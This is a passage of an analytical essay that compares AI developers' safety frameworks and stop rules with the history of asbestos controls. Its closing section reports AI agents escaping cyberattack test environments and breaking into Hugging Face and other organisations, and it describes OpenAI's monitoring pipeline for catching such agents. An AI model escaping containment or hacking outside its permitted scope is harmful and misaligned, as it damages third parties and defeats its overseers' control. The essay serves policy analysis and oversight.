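For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic mainly promises to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its staff may therefore use the model for some weeks before outsiders learn of the risk.

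Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and it has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Google also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a stop rule.

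### How Anthropic's stop rule changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could revise it and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

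Anthropic could also change which safeguards counted as adequate. In that same version, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for defeating the filters than from theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

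Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced the general commitment with three that depend on competitors. The wording below is from version 3.4.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
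| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good | When it has caught up |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

"Highly capable" here means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore has no written duty to delay a model that has crossed only the weapons or sabotage thresholds. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

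Neither delay applies when several companies are equally advanced and at least one of them is careless. A delay also shrinks the lead that triggers it, so if Anthropic were six months ahead, the rule could hold it back for about six months at most before its rivals caught up. If three equally advanced companies all adopted the rule for a company in the lead, none would have to stop under it.

Anthropic made the change because it feared a close race with careless rivals. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

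*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow, and it welcomes the new Risk Reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

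The disagreement depends on whether one company's restraint influences the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it often does. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because recruits and customers favour the companies that adopt them. If so, an unconditional promise to stop might have spread too, which weakens the case for dropping it. Amodei would probably answer that the leading company has the most influence, so a company that stopped and fell behind would lose much of it. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the whole industry to slow down and proposes laws to require this.

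Anthropic may yet add a rule about the pace of AI development. In October it set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing a framework on the subject, and promised to explain why if it decided not to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### OpenAI's stop rule at Critical

OpenAI's stop rule is shorter and does not depend on having a lead. For each of the three dangers it tracks, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, the halt lasts until OpenAI has written the standard. A separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. The halt could therefore be long or very short, depending on how hard the standard is to write.

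The halt may also come late for self-improvement. A model can reach Critical by speeding up research so that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, three months would produce about three generations before the condition was met. OpenAI's other condition, an AI agent better than human research scientists, might trigger the halt sooner.

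OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which drew criticism when the framework came out, as Fortune (2025) reported. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes this as reflecting growing competitive pressure. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic need not delay unless it has evidence about its rivals. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

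The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 does not seem to have changed the Critical rule so far. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply at every capability level, so it could be stricter than the existing rule. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

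OpenAI proposed limits shared by all developers partly to remove the reason for competitor clauses, since companies that took more precautions would no longer fall behind. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Who checks

The companies do most of the checking themselves. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, handles reports of breaches and interprets the policy. Staff can report breaches anonymously, the board receives a summary each quarter, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. A complaint about the officer must be able to reach a member of the board.

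In 2024, Anthropic disclosed two lapses it had found in following its own safety policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. It judged the risk minimal. It then extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin, reasoning that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and both changes may have been sensible, but a company that checks itself can also resolve a breach by relaxing the rule.

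Outsiders have had trouble establishing who does the checking at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Anthropic also uses outside reviewers, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company and who publish their own comments. It must commission a full review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

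Embedded evaluators are a newer kind of check. They are outside researchers who work within a company with access close to that of its own staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. OpenAI announced its first four in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
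- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models, far more than Irving Selikoff got when he asked for company records on asbestos. ITPro does not describe any power that would let them block a training run or a release. They report on alignment and safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

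The terms of publication will matter a great deal, as they did in asbestos research, where Turner & Newall's right of approval let it press for changes to Peto's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for publication, dispute resolution, and conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tested how much such documents commit a company to. They scored each of twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for every score.

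Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards ("risk treatment") | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

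The gap is widest for governance. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Both are common in banks and airlines, so the companies cannot easily blame the immaturity of AI science for lacking them. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Stelling and her co-authors conclude that the documents work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

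The percentages show whether the researchers found a commitment, not how good it was, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company may do more or less than it has written down. AI risk management is young, so a low score against the standards of nuclear power is partly to be expected. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the top score belongs to a version that no longer applies.

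### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used internally. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

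Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break, and a promise to "strongly consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. The companies also keep their legal documents separate from their main policies, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's rule to halt at the Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework, so it is uncertain whether breaking that rule would count as breaching the document that the law covers.

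California used older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also accuses the company of withholding information from state investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has worked constructively with the state.

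No court has ruled on these claims, one of which is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, a company could face legal action over a published safety promise even when no AI law enforces it.

### A model at Critical, step by step

OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model at that level. Under the April 2025 framework, a model whose tests suggest it has reached Critical would go through the following steps.

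1. **Classification.** A model is at Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many", which ones are hardened, and when it has tested enough.

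2. **The halt.** OpenAI must halt further development if it has not yet specified a Critical standard for safeguards. If it has written one before the test results arrive, the halt does not apply. The instruction does not define "further development", so OpenAI also has to decide whether the halt covers only this model or its successors too, and whether staff may go on using and testing the model.

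3. **Writing the standard.** OpenAI's own staff write the standard that ends the halt. The instruction sets no minimum duration and does not require an outsider to approve the result.

4. **Judging the safeguards.** The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership. If the group recommends waiting, the leadership can reject the advice. The board's committee oversees the decision, so an overruled group would at least have somebody above the leadership looking at its case.

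5. **Release.** The framework does not ban the release of a Critical model. Once OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it may release the model to everyone or only to selected customers.

6. **Competitors.** If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, subject to the conditions it set itself.

7. **Revision.** OpenAI can amend the framework while a model is going through these steps. It was already rewriting the framework when it placed Astra at Critical.

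## Whether the controls on asbestos worked, and what ended its use

AI developers have had safeguards tied to capability thresholds for only a few years, but asbestos controls have a record going back to 1932. The controls made factories much less dusty but did far less for the builders, fitters and mechanics who worked with asbestos products. Exposure limits were only one of several causes of the collapse in consumption in rich countries.

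### Enforcement in the factories

British inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 regulations between 1931 and 1968, according to a count that Gee and Greenberg cite. The history of the Hebden Bridge factory in Yorkshire suggests that inspectors failed to enforce the rules, though the low number could also mean that firms obeyed them or that inspectors preferred persuasion. The local MP, Max Madden, complained that nobody had enforced the regulations at the factory. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, then issued a report strongly criticising the inspectors.

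Dust levels did fall, however. Baur (2018), in *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, draws on more than 26,000 measurements, mostly from German workplaces that processed asbestos. The dustiest tenth of the readings were above 100 f/ml in the early 1950s, 40 in the early 1960s, 10 in the 1970s and 3 in the early 1980s, a fall of 97% in about thirty years. Baur is a severe critic of the industry, so he has no reason to flatter it. But much of the improvement came before Germany set its first limit in 1973. And in the early 1980s a tenth of the readings were still above 3 f/ml, when Britain's limit for white asbestos was 2 f/ml and about to fall to 1.

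Factories also looked safer than they were, because sick workers had left. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union safety adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because it overlooks the workers whose deaths would have proved the harm. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, had described the same mistake in 1898.

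### Selikoff's insulation workers

Irving Selikoff and his colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from a list of the 632 members of two branches of the insulation workers' union in the New York and New Jersey area on 1 January 1943. They traced every member to the end of 1962, whether or not he was still in the trade, and compared the number of deaths with the number expected from the death rates of white American men of the same ages.

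The abstract of their 1964 paper, *Asbestos exposure and neoplasia*, reports that 45 of the men had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against 6.6 expected, and describes the men's exposure as "relatively light, intermittent". The team kept following the survivors, along with 833 men who first took up the work between 1943 and 1962. The table gives results to the end of 1976 from Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, in *Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976*.

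| Group | All deaths (expected) | Lung cancer (expected) | Mesothelioma | Asbestosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 632 members in 1943 | 478 (328.9) | 93 (13.3) | 38 | 41 |
| 833 later recruits, first 20 years after starting | 23 (39.8) | 2 (1.1) | 0 | 0 |
| The same recruits, 20 to 34 years after starting | 39 (24.8) | 8 (1.8) | 3 | 6 |

The later recruits clearly illustrate the latency lacuna. For 20 years they died less often than other men, as new manual workers usually do, because people in poor health rarely take such jobs. An observer in the early 1960s could have concluded that the trade had become safe. Lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis then appeared as they had among the older men.

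Selikoff and colleagues estimated that insulators had breathed an average of 4 to 12 f/ml, which is 40 to 120 times today's American limit. But the limit OSHA adopted in 1971 was 12 f/ml, and the earlier guideline was roughly 30, so perfect enforcement of the rules of the time would have changed little for most of these men. The estimate is uncertain because hardly anyone measured dust in insulation work before the mid-1960s, and exposure may have been much higher at times.

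The Rochdale formula also gives too low a risk for them. The 632 men had 93 ÷ 13.3 = 7 times the expected lung cancer, which at a K of 0.01 would require 600 fibre-years of exposure:

- At 12 f/ml, a man would need 600 ÷ 12 = 50 years of work.
- At 4 f/ml, he would need 600 ÷ 4 = 150 years.

Either the dust was worse than the estimate, or each fibre did more harm than at Rochdale. Smoking may explain part of the gap if insulators smoked more than other American men, but it doesn't cause mesothelioma or asbestosis. Defenders of white asbestos can point out that these men also breathed brown asbestos, which became common in insulation during the Second World War. But the products the insulators used contained only white asbestos until about the early 1940s, when many of the older men had already worked for 15 years or more.

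The 632 men were a small group, so in 1967 the team enrolled all 17,800 members of the union in the United States and Canada. *Asbestos Disease Among Insulation Workers* (Selikoff, 1980) reports 175 deaths from mesothelioma among the 17,800.

### Why factory limits missed builders and fitters

An exposure limit depends on the employer measuring the dust, but fewer than 10% of American insulators stayed with one company throughout their working lives. They moved between building sites, refineries, power stations and ships, sometimes working in the open and sometimes in cramped compartments.

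Lemen and Landrigan note that the engineering controls used to suppress dust in factories were also hard to apply to construction and other outdoor work, which led some people in the 1960s to question whether one limit could cover every workplace. They add that industry representatives at a New York conference on asbestos agreed that the only way to prevent asbestos cancers was to eliminate its use. But the British industry was still defending controlled use in 1976.

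Dust also reached people who did not work with asbestos themselves, such as carpenters, electricians and plumbers on sites where other workers were spraying it onto buildings. Lemen and Bingham report in *A Case Study in Avoiding a Deadly Legacy in Developing Countries* that the air around spraying work measured 70 f/ml at 10 feet from the nozzle and 3 f/ml at 25 feet.

Products that bind asbestos fibre in another material release less of it, but workers' exposure can still exceed legal limits. *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America within a Global Public Health* (Algranti, Ramos-Bonilla and colleagues, 2019) describes 103 full-shift measurements from workers in 18 Colombian brake repair shops. A quarter exceeded 0.1 f/ml, then the legal limit in Colombia.

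Julian Peto, whose work discredited the limit of 2 fibres per millilitre, later said it was a "stupid mistake" that asbestos cancer research had focused on factories and not on users. About half of the roughly 600,000 people on Germany's register of asbestos workers had worked in construction.

### Quebec, Brazil and the importing countries

In 1952 Dr Knox, the Turner Brothers company doctor, visited the Canadian mines. He wrote that he had been "assured" that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous. This evidence was similar to that of the pensioners' party, but second-hand. The industry had by then suppressed the first cancer cases among the miners, and producers would later advertise the miners' good health.

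The air was also cleaner in the mines than in the mills. Lemen and Bingham cite measurements, not limited to Canada, that averaged 2.5 f/ml in asbestos mines and up to 70 f/ml in some milling processes.

Brazilian federal law allowed white asbestos until 2017, and the country had its own mine and factories and more than 25 million houses with asbestos-cement roofs. Researchers measured dust levels well above 0.1 f/ml in mining and milling, and in workshops that made sealing cord and gaskets. Algranti and colleagues looked for laboratories that could count fibres and found only one in the country, so almost nobody could check whether workplaces met an exposure limit.

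Brazil's official death statistics are much more reassuring, but Algranti and colleagues blame missed diagnoses and think it implausible that Brazil protected its workers better than Argentina did. Until about 2000, Brazil used 20 times as much asbestos as Argentina, or roughly four times as much per person, yet Argentina recorded a mesothelioma death rate three to five times higher. A study in Rio de Janeiro supports their explanation. Where both death certificates for mesothelioma and laboratory findings existed, the diagnoses agreed in only about a third of cases.

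Their own trade figures suggest another possible explanation. Between 1980 and 2003 Argentina imported more than 10,000 tons of blue and brown asbestos from South Africa, while Brazil, with nearly five times the population, imported at most 8,000. Since blue asbestos is far more potent than white in causing mesothelioma, Argentina would have more of the disease even if both countries recorded every case. That would support the claim that white asbestos is less dangerous, but not the claim that Brazil controlled the dust.

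India's records are worse. *Global use of asbestos* (Frank, 2020) reports that India had no officially recorded cases of mesothelioma, and that the country's asbestos industry cited this as evidence that Indians are genetically protected from asbestos disease. But one Indian hospital treated 32 mesothelioma patients in a single year.

Frank concludes that no country has ever documented safe use of asbestos. A well-run plant may well keep to a low exposure limit, but controlled use is a claim that whole countries can use asbestos safely. The lack of documentation doesn't prove that they can't, because a government that doesn't record mesothelioma could not document safe use even if it had achieved it.

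Thailand, which the Canadian industry chose as a market, shows how controlled use fared in practice. In the 1980s its energy minister said that asbestos had been "badly used" in the past and that present use was totally different. The Thai official responsible for asbestos control, Dr Virah Mavichak, contradicted him, saying that "we don't have the trained people" or the proper equipment. Lemen saw refugees and workers building housing from asbestos board at a camp in Chonburi province. They had no dust controls, did not know of the danger, and went home in contaminated clothes.

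### Canada's case against the French ban

France banned asbestos in 1997, with temporary exceptions for white asbestos (chrysotile) where no less harmful substitute existed. Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. It requested consultations on 28 May 1998, according to the WTO's *European Communities* (2017), a reprint of the first ruling. Brazil supported Canada and argued, according to WTO records of the case, that "modern, controlled uses of chrysotile" already protected people and that the ban merely appeased French public opinion.

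Under world trade rules, a government may not treat an imported product worse than a "like" domestic product, except through measures necessary to protect human life or health. In September 2000 a panel found that asbestos and its substitutes were like products, so the ban broke the rule, but that the health exception justified the ban. Canada appealed.

In 2001 the Appellate Body reversed the finding that the products were alike. It reasoned that a fibre that causes cancer differs physically from a less carcinogenic one, and that Canada had offered no evidence that buyers regarded the two as interchangeable. One member wanted to rule definitively that they were not alike. The Appellate Body then considered Canada's four arguments that the ban was unnecessary.

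| Canada's argument | The Appellate Body's answer |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not show that white asbestos cement endangers health | All four scientific experts consulted by the panel agreed that it does |
| The panel should have put a number on the risk | A government may assess a risk in words as well as in numbers |
| France overlooked the danger of using substitutes without controls | A government may allow a less risky product in place of a highly risky one |
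| Controlled use was a reasonable alternative to a ban | It would not have achieved France's aim |

The last answer depended on France's aim, which was to halt the spread of asbestos disease. Each government may choose its own level of health protection, so an alternative to the ban also had to achieve a halt, while restricting trade less. The panel had found that the effectiveness of controlled use in general "remains to be demonstrated". Even where employers applied it more reliably, workers could still face a significant risk. Its effectiveness was especially doubtful for building workers and people doing their own repairs, who were the main users of asbestos cement. By Canada's own figures, cement products accounted for 90% of the white asbestos France imported.

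Canada objected that the experts had no expertise in controlled use. The objection has some force, because knowing that a fibre causes cancer is different from knowing how well builders can control dust. But the Appellate Body generally left the weighing of evidence to the panel, so it did not reopen the question.

The ruling depended heavily on France's aim of stopping the disease altogether, since almost any control leaves some risk. A country that only wanted to reduce the risk to, say, 1% might have had a harder case to make. The ruling also left other countries free to keep buying asbestos. Still, controlled use should have had its best chance in France, a rich country with experienced inspectors, and its defenders could not persuade the panel that it worked there.

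### Whether the doctrine had stop rules

Exposure limits applied to dust, not to the amount of asbestos produced, so controlled use could have stopped production only through a separate rule about the fibre itself.

The British industry came closest to a voluntary halt when it withdrew blue asbestos before any law banned it. But this moved part of the trade to other buyers, as South African mines went on exporting. Between 1980 and 2003 Mexico bought more than 30,000 tons of blue and brown asbestos from South Africa, and six other Latin American countries, not counting Argentina, bought between 1,000 and 8,000 tons each.

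The International Labour Organization's 1986 convention contained real stop rules, prohibiting the use of blue asbestos and the spraying of asbestos. Both practices were already in decline. The British navy had stopped spraying its ships in 1963. By the late 1980s all the amphiboles, which include blue asbestos, together made up less than 3% of the asbestos in use, according to Lemen and Bingham, so a ban on blue asbestos left more than 97% of the market untouched.

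Producers could also have refused to supply buyers who broke the rules. This would have suited the doctrine, because a mining company can cut off a customer without waiting for a government to act. To turn their "responsible-use policy" into a stop rule, Quebec's producers would have had to inspect their customers' factories and the building sites those factories supplied, and to accept that a refused buyer could turn to Russia or Zimbabwe. Neither the exposure limits nor the ILO convention required exporters to do this. A serious rule would have stopped shipments to markets like Thailand in the 1980s, where nobody enforced the limits.

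### Lawsuits, substitutes and bans

American companies used more than 700,000 tons of asbestos a year in the 1960s and 1970s. By 2000 consumption had fallen by 98%, to 14,600 tons, although the country had no general ban. Lemen and Landrigan credit regulation, bans on particular uses, and lawsuits by injured workers, but they don't separate the three effects. Over the same period OSHA cut its exposure limit from 12 to 0.1 fibers per milliliter, which made asbestos more expensive to use. The limits therefore probably helped to end its use in the United States.

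Lawsuits did this more abruptly. Johns-Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with asbestos claims, while it was still profitable. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion, or about eleven times its peak annual profit, which was almost £9 million in 1965 (nearly £90 million in 1994 prices). Claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, also brought the insurers at Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s. Some insurers had seen the danger much earlier, and in 1918 American and Canadian firms were already declining to cover asbestos workers.

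Asbestos had been cheap partly because workers, their families and health services paid for most of the damage, and the lawsuits charged companies for that harm. For decades Turner Brothers paid about £1 a week to widows of workers who had died with asbestosis, a rate that barely changed after the 1930s. Bill Sells, a former director of Johns-Manville, argued in 1994 that research, insistent warnings and rigorous dust reduction "could have saved lives" and probably the company and the product too. This is the best defence of controlled use as it might have been, but it assumes that customers would have kept buying asbestos after hearing the warnings.

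Companies could drop asbestos more easily once they had a substitute. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. Gee and Greenberg blame their slow spread on the low price of asbestos and on industry cartels that tried to hold substitutes back. Tariffs can also slow their spread, and according to Frank, India kept tariffs low on asbestos and high on safer substitutes.

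Industry forecasts of the cost of a ban have been pessimistic. In Brazil, the São Paulo industry federation predicted that a ban would cut the supply of roof tiles by 69%, but a study coordinated by the University of Campinas found that substitutes would add no more than 10% to costs and that only mining jobs would be lost.

Most of the decline in Europe's asbestos use came before the bans. Imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 and had fallen to 100,000 by 1993. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, Germany in 1993, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the EU-wide ban took full effect in 2005. Baur says lobbying delayed the bans. In 1979 the German asbestos trade association told ministries that a ban would endanger the economy and many jobs. The bans mainly ended the remaining use and prevented a revival. They also covered the builders and home repairers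 whom exposure limits had missed, because shops could no longer sell them asbestos sheet.

The United States acted much later. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining imports and uses of white asbestos, chiefly in chlorine production, and gave some plants up to 12 years to convert. In June 2025 it told a federal court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan in July, leaving the ban in place while industry groups continued to challenge it in court.

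Canada's last asbestos mines stopped work in 2011, and the country banned asbestos in 2018. Canada's asbestos output had been shrinking for decades, and it fell from 1.1 million tons in 1981 to 0.7 million in 1985. In 2017, Brazil's Supreme Court declared the federal law that permitted white asbestos unconstitutional, which extended the prohibition to production and export. The asbestos industry appealed, and a state law later let mining for export continue.

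More than 60 countries had banned asbestos by 2020. But Algranti and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 80% of the world's people lived in countries without a ban. Russia, China and Kazakhstan mine most of the asbestos still produced, and China and India together use about half of it.

### The cost of delay

The most specific estimate of what an earlier ban would have saved comes from a 1999 study by Heerings for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg summarise. It compared the Dutch ban of 1993 with a hypothetical ban in 1965, by which time most experts had accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

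| | Expected, 1969 to 2030 | Avoidable with a ban in 1965 | Share avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 52,600 | 34,000 | 65% |
| Building and compensation costs (guilders) | 67 billion | 41 billion | 61% |

Each of the 28 years of delay therefore added about 1,200 victims on average, and the avoidable costs come to roughly €19 billion at the fixed guilder-euro rate. The other 18,600 victims would have fallen ill anyway, because they had breathed the dust before 1965.

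The campaign group that commissioned the estimate wanted bans, although the expected totals came from the Dutch government. A ban would have been harder to carry out in 1965 than in 1993 because some uses still lacked good substitutes. Asbestos also saved some lives, for instance in fire protection and brakes. In 1967 the *Lancet* wrote that it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" such a valuable material in all circumstances. The journal offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and it greatly underestimated the number of people asbestos would kill.

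An imperfect ban in 1965 might have saved fewer than 34,000 people, but even half that number would be 17,000 people in one country, which went on using asbestos for nearly three more decades.

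## What AI developers did when models reached thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI developers whose models reached a capability threshold added safeguards and carried on. From July to November, OpenAI and Anthropic together stopped or delayed training, testing, internal use or release eleven times. A threshold clearly caused one of those halts or delays and helped cause another. Most of the rest followed an incident or were the company's own choice.

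### Thresholds that stopped nothing

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. A month later OpenAI saw its models approaching the High level in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing, consulted outside experts and added security controls.

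In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyberattack ability for the first time, again as a precaution, and released it with extra safeguards. That month Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its research threshold, and then dropped its general promise to pause. An Anthropic board member, quoted by Semafor, described the new policy as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

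In June Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. The Next Web describes it as a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's two weapons thresholds. Four days before the launch, Anthropic had called for leading developers to slow down together, but it did not pause on its own.

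The thresholds may still have influenced what developers did. According to GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That rule gives a company a reason to finish its safeguards early, and if it does, the rule never causes a pause. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a case in which nobody intended to apply the rule.

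### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three similar cases that other developers disclosed over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's model Muse hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access during a security test. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

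All four developers were running the kind of tests that capability thresholds depend on, so a check just before release would have come too late. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to let it try dangerous things, sometimes without the safeguards that the released version would have. The developer therefore needs protection in place during the tests, before the results show how much the model requires. Measuring asbestos dust never created this problem, because a dust sampler doesn't release fibre.

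OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards it applies to customers would have prevented the attack. If so, it was guarding customers' use of its models more closely than some of its own testing. It had concentrated its monitoring on use by staff and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring did not cover all other training and testing in which models used tools.

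OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment before staff made large-scale use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. But it is unclear whether a large evaluation counts as use by staff, and Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The framework required protection at particular stages and capability levels, and the model caused harm at a stage that OpenAI was watching less closely.

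OpenAI quickly paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each remaining workload whether it was safe to resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring.

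In the new monitoring, classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, if staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

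OpenAI then replayed the Hugging Face attack with this system running. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the attack, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

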